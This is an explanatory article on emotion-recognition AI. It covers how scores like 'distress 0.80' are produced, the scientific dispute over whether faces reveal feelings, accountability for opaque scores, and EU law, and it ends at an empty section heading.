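# What therapists, educators and judges would need explained when AI infers emotion

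## What does emotion AI infer, and why is it called a black box?

Emotion AI is software that assigns an emotional or mental state to a person from their face, voice, writing, posture or bodily signals. Researchers usually call the field affective computing. In early systems, an expert chose a few things to measure, such as vocal pitch, and a small statistical model turned the measurements into a label like "angry" or "sad". Neural networks, which learn from examples what to measure, later replaced most of these systems, and large language models that accept images and sound are now replacing those networks. In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the early models "relatively compact and interpretable". They list the difficulty of seeing how a system gets from evidence to judgement among the field's core challenges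 today.

The people who read the output are often not engineers. More than 80 schools in Cincinnati used Clairity, an app in which a talking owl transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to determine a student's risk of suicide, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*.

In a hypothetical case, emotion AI analyses a recorded video conversation with a student, Dana, and produces a single line, "distress 0.80". Dana's therapist sees that line before a session, a teacher sees it on a classroom dashboard, and a judge finds it in the file for a hearing at which Dana will speak. Each of them has a different decision to make, and how much the number can help depends on how the software arrived at it.

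### From a recording to a message

Kintsugi Voice, a depression-screening tool from a San Francisco start-up, is a useful example because its makers published most of the steps. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Software stored each answer at 16,000 samples a second, so even the shortest recording contained about 400,000 numbers.

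Feature extraction replaces those numbers with descriptions of the sound. The study's supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), lists them. A phonetician would recognise the mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the voice carries in each of 40 frequency bands from moment to moment, and the 20 coefficients that summarise the shape of that spectrum. Others come from data2vec, a neural network built by Meta that turns speech into lists of 1,024 numbers, none of which has a name. Another tool, which engineers normally use to tell speakers apart, adds 512 more. The makers then used kernel principal component analysis to compress everything into 1,024 measures of how closely a new recording resembles earlier ones. Each measure mixes all the inputs, so an expert can no longer pick out the few that were recognisable before.

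The components enter a neural network with four layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The network's final output is a single number, which the makers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. During training, the network went through 10,442 recordings with known questionnaire results fifty times, and an automatic procedure adjusted the weights after every batch of 32 to reduce the error. Many emotion systems instead give each label a score. These scores usually add up to 1, so "distress 0.80" may mean only that distress fitted better than the other available labels.

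The last step is to turn the score into a message using thresholds. The Kintsugi screen showed "Signs of Depression Detected" for scores above 0.5631, "Signs of Depression Not Detected" for scores below 0.4449, and "Further Evaluation Recommended" for scores in between. A person who scored 0.57 therefore got the same message as a person who scored 0.99. The makers chose both cut-offs to keep errors down, and 0.5631 does not correspond to any change in a person's voice.

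Of 4,456 people in the validation set, 920 fell in the middle band. Among the rest, the tool flagged 71.3% of those whose questionnaire pointed to moderate or severe depression (74.0% of women and 59.3% of men) and cleared 73.5% of the others.

### Where the labels come from

A network of this kind can only learn to reproduce the labels in its training data. Kintsugi's labels came from the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on which people rate their own symptoms, with a cut-off of 10 points out of 27. Strictly speaking, the network learned to predict how people fill in that form. Other developers use quite different labels, and the same word, "sad", can record any of the following.

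| Source of the label | Example | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Performers | JAFFE: ten Japanese women posed six expressions | What somebody had instructions to show |
| Outside annotators | AffectNet: 318,969 face images, one or two annotators each | What a stranger saw |
| Self-report | DEAP: 32 people rated their responses to music videos | What the person reported feeling |
| The stimulus | SEED: brain recordings made during film clips | What the clip was supposed to evoke |
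| Clinical questionnaire | E-DAIC: interviews with 275 US adults | Symptoms the person reported on a form |

Early emotion datasets relied on posed expressions. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) traces the move from laboratory performances to clips from feature films, which look more natural but still mostly show actors. Emotion labels now more commonly come from hired observers because, as *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains, observers are easier to find than people willing to report their own emotions, and several can rate the same moment.

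Questionnaire labels sound the most medical, and it is easy to read too much into them. According to *SIGMA* (2026), the E-DAIC participants answered advertisements and flyers and were not selected by diagnosis. They filled in the eight-item PHQ-8 before talking to a virtual interviewer. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the corpus, calls the labels "self-report screening scores rather than clinical diagnoses" and treats its task as screening throughout.

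### Face, voice, text and general-purpose models

Face systems have an intermediate vocabulary, called action units, that other emotion AI systems mostly lack. An action unit is a coded movement of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the brow, and it describes a face without naming an emotion. The free toolkit in *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) outputs action units, gaze direction and an emotion label separately, so users can at least tell them apart. Many other face models go directly from pixels to an emotion label such as "sad".

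Tone of voice mostly conveys activation (how calm or stirred up someone is), while words convey more about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is). Mohammad (2021) points out in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* that many text systems measure only how emotional the language is, whatever their stated goal. A student's essay about a funeral, for example, may contain sad words even if the student isn't sad.

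A multimodal language model takes an image or a recording together with a written question and writes its answer word by word. Whoever writes the question supplies the labels, so no engineer has to fix them in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 such models 11,072 faces and a list of permitted emotions. The best, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, matched the existing label on 61.55% of the faces, with about 82% for happiness and 9% for contempt. Depression researchers use language models in a similar way. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested answers to PHQ-8 items in three formats: digits, letters, and letters in the opposite order. Changing only the format of a question can change the answer, which is a source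 of error that a fixed classifier does not have.

### Four claims in one number

Affect inference is the step from a measured signal to a claim about what a person feels or what state they are in. A score like "Distress 0.80" doesn't show how many such steps somebody has taken. It might mean that Dana's brow lowered and her lip corners dropped, that her face wore what people would call a distressed expression, or that she felt distress. A therapist may also take it as evidence that she is depressed, a teacher that she is disengaged, or a judge that she is remorseful or lying.

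These claims need different evidence. A second coder with the video can check the movement. A panel can check the expression, since the usual standard is agreement among observers. Only Dana has direct access to the feeling, and her account may be incomplete or guarded. The conclusion requires information from outside the recording, such as a clinical interview, knowledge of what the class was doing that morning, or the other evidence in the case.

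Psychologists dispute how far expressions reveal feelings, but the gap between the two already appears in the data that developers use. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state immediately afterwards. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On activation, the audio model reached 0.48 against outside observers but only about 0.03 against the speakers. On valence, most models managed around 0.3 against the speakers. The human observers' own activation ratings also showed almost no agreement with the speakers' (-0.04), so a better model trained on those observers would copy them more exactly but be no closer to the speaker.

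Results are better when people talk about something that matters to them. On the monologues with the highest personal significance, one language model reached 0.8 for valence. This result deserves some caution because the same model also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand.

Written messages have the same problem. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between customers' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators was only 0.21, where 1 is again perfect agreement. Some researchers now label a participant's expression separately from the emotion the participant reports, as in the dataset in *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025).

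Mohammad says machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but he thinks they can infer some small aspect of it, or of what someone is trying to convey, well enough to be useful. That position is defensible for a customer-service bot. It helps Dana's judge very little, because the screen shows the word "distress" without indicating which of the four claims the software was built to support.

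### Why people call it a black box

A model is a black box when the people who use it, or are judged with it, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale of the model. They call for different remedies, and Kintsugi's history shows fairly well how the causes differ.

Secrecy is the simplest. A company may withhold its code, weights and data to protect its business, but a court order or the company's own decision can end that. For example, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company was closing and would release its core work to the public. Anyone can now download the successor to the tool described above, although the voice recordings stay private to protect the speakers. By contrast, Clarigent Health, the company behind the Cincinnati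 app, vacated its office and its website went offline in early 2025, so a school with a question about an old risk score may have nobody to ask.

Published information does little for readers who lack the training to use it. The public page for the successor, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, uses Python code to explain how to move the thresholds, which a clinic worried about missed cases might want to do. Teaching, or someone patient enough to explain the code, can fix this kind of opacity. A better choice of inputs can also help. *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2023) recommends action units as a readable starting point, because most people can understand a facial movement but almost nobody can understand a long vector of extracted features.

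AI systems can be too large for even experts to understand. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, reserve the term "black-box" for systems whose learned logic resists meaningful inspection even by specialists. They contrast these with "glass-box" systems such as a logistic regression, where an auditor can see how much each variable counts, though a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for anyone to understand.

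The released Kintsugi model was adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition network, using about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people. Its makers state that it relies on the sound of the voice and not on the words. But Whisper was built to turn speech into text, so its internal representations already contained a lot of information about words, and the adapted model may still use it. An expert could not tell by reading all the model's weights. She would have to test the model from outside, for example by playing it one sentence in many voices and then many sentences in one voice. Rystrøm and colleagues expect audits of black-box systems in general to take this indirect form.

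### The vocabulary of explanation

Researchers deal with opacity that comes from scale in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose actual calculation a person can follow. If Dana's score were 0.5 for a lowered brow plus 0.3 for a downturned mouth, her therapist could redo the sum. Or they can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has output its 0.80, such as a heat map laid over Dana's face. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input feature a share of the output, say 0.30 to the brow and 0.10 to the mouth.

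Johnson and colleagues explain that either approach can give local or global explanations. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why this recording of Dana got 0.80. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example that lowered brows tend to raise the distress score, whoever is on camera. A judge considering one person will mostly want a local explanation, while a school deciding whether to buy the software needs a global one.

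An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually did. One that attributes a score to Dana's brow is unfaithful if the score came from the lighting. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true. "Her voice trembled" could persuade a courtroom even if the software never received any sound. Language models can most easily produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because they write fluent reasons on request. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such reasons can seem authoritative even when they don't reflect what the output was based on.

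Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. A distress score of 0.80 is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 people who receive it are distressed. Mazur and colleagues describe Kintsugi's score as a measure of confidence, but the accuracy figures they report do not test whether 0.80 means 80%. There is reason to doubt that it would in an ordinary clinic, because the same high score will be wrong more often where fewer people are depressed. Just over 45% of their volunteers scored above 10 on the questionnaire, whereas they put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. The successor model's raw scores are not presented as probabilities and only tend to rise as the questionnaire total rises. On a scale like that, 0.80 would place Dana above somebody at 0.70 but would not be a probability.

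## Does an emotion score mean what its label says?

Calibration compares a score with the labels in a test set, so a score can be well calibrated even when those labels are wrong. If strangers labelled the faces, a perfectly calibrated distress score of 0.80 means there is an 80% chance that a stranger would see distress in Dana's face. Dana's therapist still has to work out what Dana feels. The therapist therefore also needs to know about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its label names.

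In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). An engineer could in principle explain how the software produced each percentage, perhaps tracing the 83% to the corners of the mouth. That explanation could be complete and correct even though the painting has no feelings. The gap between explaining a score and showing that it describes a feeling is harder to notice with a living person, because she does have feelings and the score may happen to match them.

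For this reason, construct validity comes before any explanation of the model. Whether a lowered brow and a downturned mouth amount to distress is a question about people, so Dana's therapist could not answer it by looking inside the software, even if the model were interpretable and she could redo its sum herself.

Researchers normally validate a new measure against a better one, but emotion has no obviously better measure. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* contrasts emotion with memory, which researchers can test using questions with right and wrong answers. Emotions can't be tested that way, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel.

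### Two theories of what a face can show

According to basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, a handful of emotions such as anger and fear are distinct biological kinds, each with a characteristic expression that people make and recognise around the world. Constructionists think the brain assembles each emotion on the spot from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation, so anger at a bus driver may look little like anger at a parent. The best-known constructionist is Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University.

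The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Barrett and Lida say the first approach looks for the features that define each emotion category, but they acknowledge that it allows instances to vary around a typical case. In *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article in Scientific American, Barrett grants that both sides expect facial movements to vary. She says they disagree about whether the movements are uniform enough to detect what someone feels. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, suggests that Barrett has spent her career refuting one extreme view, that everyday emotion words perfectly match innate programs, while Ekman has spent his refuting another, that expressions are pure social convention.

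Basic-emotion theorists and constructionists still disagree. Van Heijst and colleagues recently proposed that basic-emotion theory explain bodily states and constructionism explain feelings. Sixteen constructionists replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025).

The choice of theory affects what data a software developer needs. If basic-emotion theory is right, the signal is in the face, and more images of faces should help software find it. If the constructionists are right, the same face means different things in different situations, and a camera pointed only at faces will miss the information needed to tell those meanings apart. Most developers started from basic-emotion theory, partly because a classifier needs a list of categories and Ekman's tradition already had one. *Labels and Emotions*, a history of the field, argues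 that a shared emphasis on facial images and emotion labels made this branch of psychology highly compatible with machine learning.

### The 2019 review and the replies to it

The modern dispute over emotion AI mostly starts from *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). A psychology journal had asked five senior scientists to examine the evidence that people express six emotions in universal ways. Barrett later wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the five began with opposing views, went through more than a thousand papers and reached a consensus (essay reposted in full in Bownds, 2024, *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?*).

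They found three weaknesses, which the ACLU of Massachusetts summarises. The link between facial expressions and emotions is not reliable, because people express the same emotion in different ways. The link is also not specific, because the same expression can accompany different emotions or none. Finally, researchers have not documented the effects of culture and context well enough to generalise.

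Some of the most persuasive evidence concerns context. In a 2008 experiment that Barrett describes in the essay, researchers put a scowling face on a body holding a dirty diaper, and viewers typically saw disgust. A 2012 study found that athletes who had just won and those who had just lost made indistinguishable faces. Professional actors don't stick to the standard expressions either. In Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett concluded from a study of actors that one facial configuration can express anger, happiness or something else depending on the context.

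Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal, rejecting the conclusion that faces are uninformative. They noted that most scientists consider expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

Researchers then disagreed about the size of the effect. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. For full expressions, coded muscle by muscle, they found an average co-occurrence effect of 0.13 between an emotion and its predicted expression, and concluded that no meaningful association exists. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy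 drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They reported that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology.

Both readings can be right. Textbooks usually give the average correlation in social psychology as about 0.2, so 1.5 times that would be about 0.3. A correlation that size is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, and it might help compare the average reactions of two large audiences. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people, so it provides very little basis for a decision about Dana.

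The link between emotion and facial expression is also much stronger for some emotions than for others. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a strong link between amusement and smiling in several studies. People who were surprised or disgusted showed the traditional expression only in a minority of cases. The evidence was very limited for sadness, anger and fear, which are closer to what a therapist or a school would want to detect.

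### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

Some scientists hoped that AI would settle the argument by finding emotion categories in large amounts of data. In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues analysed machine-learning studies from both sides. They found that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had put into them, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). For instance, a classifier with six permitted answers will sort every face into one of six groups. Its success shows that it can learn those labels, but not whether emotions come in those six kinds.

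Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, show in detail how this can happen. An earlier team had scanned five people's brains while they watched more than 2,000 video clips, and had reported that the brain patterns lined up with ratings of 34 emotions. Westlin and colleagues point to three choices that favoured this result:

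- The earlier team turned other people's ratings of the clips into yes-or-no answers and averaged them, which removed differences in how individuals felt.
- It kept only the brain locations that those averages predicted best.
- It told the algorithm to find 27 groups in every brain, a number that came from a previous study of the ratings.

Westlin and colleagues reran the grouping on whole-brain data and let the data determine the number of groups for each person, which ranged from 11 to 14. Although everyone had watched the same clips, two groups from different people shared on average only about 7% of their clips. The groups were also almost unrelated to the emotion ratings (about 0.014 on a scale where 1 is complete dependence).

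This is a strong criticism of the original analysis but weaker support for constructionism. There were only five participants, and the new groups matched ratings of broader affective qualities no better than they matched the emotion words, so it isn't clear what they represent. Barrett is a co-author and a founder of one of the two camps, and the warning about assumptions applies to her side too.

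Research on AI models has also supported a third theory, semantic space theory, which holds that emotions are both categories and matters of degree. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) compared 30 components learned by AI models with human ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 broader dimensions. One component tracked anxiety, excitement and fear together. The researchers took the overall pattern as support for the theory.

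In the 2026 article, Barrett and colleagues propose that researchers test rival theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context. That seems right, and it would be a fairer test than either camp has usually used.

### What follows if angry people scowl 35% of the time

InternetUA also repeats the best-known number in this debate, that people in Western studies scowl in only about 35% of angry episodes. In her *Scientific American* article, Barrett attributes the figure to meta-analyses, limits it to urban cultures and counts partial scowls. In 2019 she put it at about 25%. The 35% figure is best treated as a rough estimate that depends on what counts as a scowl.

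Suppose a program detects every scowl and reports it as anger. Out of 100 angry episodes, it would catch the 35 in which the person scowls and miss the other 65. A better camera or scowl detector would not change that.

The share of scowls that mean anger is different from the share of the time that angry people scowl, which is 35%. It also depends on how often people are angry and how often they scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating, hearing a bad pun or having gas. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a short news item about the 2019 review, makes roughly the mistake of confusing the two when it reports that a scowl "indicates anger only 30 percent of the time".

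If people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments of video, the 35% figure means they scowl in 35 of those 100. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how much the setting matters.

| | Relaxed conversation | Difficult exam |
|---|---|---|
| Angry scowls | 35 | 35 |
| Scowls in the 900 moments without anger | 36 (4%) | 180 (20%) |
| All scowls | 71 | 215 |
| Share of scowls that mean anger | 49% | 16% |

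The first column roughly matches Barrett's statement in the 2024 essay that half of Westerners' scowls aren't angry. In that setting a scowl is evidence of anger, as basic-emotion researchers rightly insist, because it raises the chance of anger from 10% to 49%. In the exam, the same scowl raises it only to 16%. Both percentages would be lower where anger is rarer.

The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence about whether someone is angry. In the relaxed conversation, 65 of the 929 moments without a scowl are angry, so seeing no scowl lowers the chance of anger from 10% to 7%. A low score from a face system is therefore a poor reason to assume that someone is fine.

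These calculations apply to a program that relies only on scowls. Software that also uses voice and words might do better, but its makers would have to show that by reporting the same two numbers, how many episodes it catches and how many of its reports are correct. Dana's case is even harder, because distress isn't one of the six emotions in the meta-analysis and has no agreed expression to count.

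### The choice of measure can change the answer

Text systems avoid the problem of reading faces, but they have to turn many sentences into one number, and there are several reasonable ways to do it. Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes the consequences in *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026). Kim analysed 351,734 written accounts of relationships to find out whether more complex stories are also more emotionally intense.

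At first Kim measured intensity by net valence, which adds up the scores for pleasant and unpleasant language and ignores the sign of the total. It had almost no correlation with complexity (-0.061). But positive and negative sentences cancel out in this measure. If one sentence scores +0.9 and the next scores -0.9, the net is zero, the same as for two neutral sentences.

Kim then tried two measures that keep the strength of each sentence. The mean absolute valence, which drops the minus signs before averaging, gave a correlation of 0.186. The root mean square, which squares the values first, giving strong sentences extra weight, gave 0.220. All three effects are small, as Kim emphasises, and the largest explains under 5% of the variation. Even so, two researchers studying the same stories could have reported different results, one finding no relationship and the other a weak positive one.

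None of these measures is a mistake, and the study didn't test which of them best matches what the writers felt. If Dana talked about a terrifying week and then about her relief at getting help, a net score might be close to neutral while a measure of intensity would be high, and a developer could label either one "distress".

### Differences between groups of people

Cultural differences are the best studied and the most disputed. Barrett writes in *Scientific American* that a wide-eyed, gasping face is a symbol of aggression in Melanesian culture, whereas Western software would probably label it fear. *Emotion*, a publication list from Barrett's Affective Science Lab, includes a 2014 article arguing from work in a remote culture that perceptions of emotion in faces are not universal, and a 2015 defence of cultural variation in response to Sauter and colleagues.

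In a much larger study on the other side of the debate, described by Lindquist (2022), researchers used machine learning to classify expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, during events such as weddings and sports. They concluded that people make 16 expressions in similar social contexts worldwide. Barrett objects that the people who labelled the training clips were all English speakers from India and could choose only emotion words, and that nobody could check what the people in the videos felt.

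An auditor of emotion AI usually compares the software's accuracy across groups by checking its output against annotators' labels. If the annotators misread one group's emotions more often than others', a model that copies them will look equally accurate for every group in the audit but still be wrong more often about that one.

The depression interviews in the E-DAIC dataset come from adults, so a system's good result on them is not evidence that it works for a 14-year-old.

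There are good reasons to expect errors with disabled and neurodivergent people, but researchers have measured those errors far less. A partly paralysed face may move very little on one side, and software could record that movement correctly but infer the wrong feeling. An autistic student may show interest without the expressions that annotators expect. Mohammad warns that a system that recognises only some forms of expression conveys to users that those are "normal" and implicitly invalidates the rest. Collections of web photographs such as AffectNet don't record who is autistic or has facial paralysis, so researchers can't use them to calculate error rates for these groups.

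Figures broken down by group can be revealing where they exist, as Kintsugi's separate figures for women and men were. A school considering a tool for Dana's class would need separate figures for students her age, and for disabled and autistic students.

### Which claims hold up best

Claims about movement are the easiest to defend, because supporters of both theories can agree on whether Dana's brow lowered. Software still sometimes misreads movement, for example in bad light, but people can find and correct those mistakes without first agreeing on what an emotion is.

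The next claim is that annotators would agree with the label, as in "Most observers would call this face distressed." Developers can test this modest claim, and it may be enough for some purposes, such as helping an actor see how a performance comes across. But its value depends on who the observers are, and Zhang and colleagues' test indicated that a model can match them well on happiness and badly on contempt.

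Claims about inner states are much weaker, though some are better supported than others. A smile is decent evidence of amusement, and a person's own words about something important to her can be quite informative. But applying a general label like "distress" to one person based on her face or voice goes well beyond what either theory's evidence supports.

Claims about intent or character are the weakest because they require two correct inferences, one about the feeling and another about the reason for it. Fear of being disbelieved and fear of being caught may produce the same facial expression. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that AI is no better than people at spotting liars. People still make these inferences with great confidence, as a Texas Ranger did when he testified that Melissa Lucio's lowered head and averted eyes meant guilt.

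## Who must account for an unexplained inference, and what does the law require?

The Texas Ranger who read guilt into Melissa Lucio's posture was a witness, so her lawyers had a chance to ask him what he based the inference on. If Dana's file contains a distress score of 0.80, there may be no witness to ask, but someone still has to account for what happens to her because of that score.

In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a licensing board or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Software can't be accountable in this sense because it can't face consequences such as being struck off a professional register. In Dana's case the possible actors are the therapist,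 teacher or judge who used the score, the institution that bought the system, and the company that built it.

### Where opacity breaks the relationship

Suppose the therapist sends Dana for an urgent psychiatric assessment because of the score, and a licensing board later asks why. The therapist could explain what caused the decision by saying that the software gave 0.80. But to justify the decision, she would have to say what 0.80 is evidence of and how often such a score is right for people like Dana. If nobody has told her this, she can only say that she trusted the product.

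Checking the decision is hard for a similar reason. If the score were a sum of brow and mouth movements, a supervisor could watch the recording and notice that Dana was squinting into a bright window. With a black box, the supervisor can only compare the score with other evidence of distress, the best of which is usually Dana's own account.

Dana is in the weakest position, because to contest the score she has to know that it exists, what it drew on and what would have changed it. The European consumer federation BEUC warns in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions when the algorithm behind them is obscure, so the organisations using it may escape scrutiny. An emotion score is also harder to disprove than a credit score. Dana can prove that she paid a bill, but she can only answer a score of 0.80 by saying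 that she wasn't distressed, and a therapist who is used to guarded patients may take the denial as a symptom.

When a decision turns out badly, opacity also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The developer says the clinic used the tool on the wrong population, the clinic says it bought a validated product, and the therapist says she followed clinic policy. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later added that the blame often falls on the person closest to the event, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

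Opacity is less to blame for some of these failures than for others. Legislators can make a producer pay for harm whether or not it was careless, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The EU's new product liability rules do roughly this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software, and they let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that a defect is likely. But they compensate for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data. A misleading note in Dana's file, or a judge who believes her a little less, wouldn't normally qualify. Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for being able to contest the score before anyone acts on it.

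### Are people any less opaque?

One objection is that human judgement is opaque too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers gave other reasons for their choice, and almost all denied that position had affected it. A therapist who explains why Dana "seemed distressed" may understand her own reasoning no better than they did. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that no human decision-maker meets.

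The objection is right about psychology, but accountability doesn't depend on an accurate record of what someone was thinking. A judge's written reasons are useful because they commit the judge to facts and rules that other people can check. If the judge writes that Dana contradicted her earlier statement, Dana's lawyer can look up the statement, but the lawyer has no similar way to check a score of "distress 0.80".

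Jon Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one input changed, which nobody can do with a judge. This advantage only helps people with access to the software, which Dana doesn't have. A model that misreads autistic students also repeats the flaw in every school that buys it, whereas a counsellor who misreads them affects the students she meets.

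So a professional can be accountable while using a tool she doesn't understand, as long as she has her own reasons for the decision. If Dana had missed two appointments and stopped answering messages, the therapist could justify an urgent call without mentioning the score. But if the therapist wouldn't have called without the score, she has to justify relying on it.

### Aspirin, lithium and the case for validation

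In a 2019 article on black-box medicine, the philosopher Alex John London argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to verify that something works can matter more than being able to explain it. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that why lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain. Doctors could responsibly use both because they had evidence of the results. Requiring explanations could do harm if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate model because it was easier to understand.

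Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to reassure anyone about an individual patient's result and may give false confidence. They recommended thorough validation instead, including tests on patients who were not in the original data.

This is a strong argument, and it should change what a therapist first asks a salesperson. An error rate for patients like hers is more useful than a colourful map of Dana's face. But the argument holds only if somebody can measure success independently of the tool. Researchers can count how many people on lithium relapse. To check an emotion score, they usually have only strangers' labels or questionnaire answers, so a successful validation shows that the score agrees with those.

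Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, show why that condition matters. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. They could detect this because a blood test measures oxygen more accurately. No such test can reveal whether a model that infers distress reproduces its annotators' mistakes about a group of people.

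The medical comparison also fits a clinic better than a court. A patient normally agrees to take lithium, and her doctor can check her blood and stop the drug. Dana can't decline a hearing, and the judge won't usually find out later whether the score was right. Good average accuracy across thousands of people also gives her no way to argue that her own case is an exception. Evidence of accuracy can therefore justify buying a system and sometimes relying on it, but Dana still needs some explanation of her own result to contest it.

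### iBorderCtrl and the secrecy of a lie detector

All of this assumes that someone outside the company can see the validation evidence. In one European case, a politician sued for information about a system that inferred deception from faces, and the court rejected most of the claim.

iBorderCtrl was a research project on border screening, which received about €4.5 million from the EU and ran from 2016 to 2019. A traveller would sit in front of a webcam at home and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would look for deception in small movements of the traveller's face, and the human guard at the crossing would receive a risk score. In an early test on 32 people, the developers reported that it was right about three times in four.

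A reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019. She said she had answered honestly, but the software classified four of her 16 answers as false. She found this out only afterwards, through a data-access request.

In 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's documents, particularly the partners' assessments of its ethics and legality. The agency released some and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

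Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal in *Breyer v REA* but let the agency keep much of the material secret. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in a democratic debate about such technology, but thought the project's partners could largely satisfy that interest by publishing their results after the research finished. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

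The case was about access to documents, so neither court ruled on whether the lie detector worked or whether a border force could lawfully use it. It does show that commercial confidentiality can cover even research the public has paid for. The courts could have lifted the secrecy but left most of it in place, so the debate about whether to build such a system had to wait until the partners had built it.

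### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice, gait or heart rate. Because the definition includes intentions, it also covers lie detectors like iBorderCtrl.

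The European Commission confirmed in guidelines from February 2025 that the emotion rules don't cover software that infers emotion from the content of a text, because written words are not biometric data, but do cover software that infers it from how somebody types. The rules therefore apply if Dana's 0.80 came from her face or voice on the video, but not if it came from a transcript of the same conversation, even though the number would look identical and the consequences for her could be just as serious. If a school bought something like Cincinnati's Clairity in a version that analysed only transcripts, the emotion rules wouldn't cover it.

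The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the detection of an obvious expression such as a smile or a frown, unless the system infers an emotion from it. The exclusion for expressions is sensible because the stricter rules then begin when the system infers a feeling from a facial movement, where the science is weaker. The exclusion for fatigue is easier to abuse, since a developer could rename a "boredom" score "tiredness" without changing the model.

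### The ban in schools and workplaces

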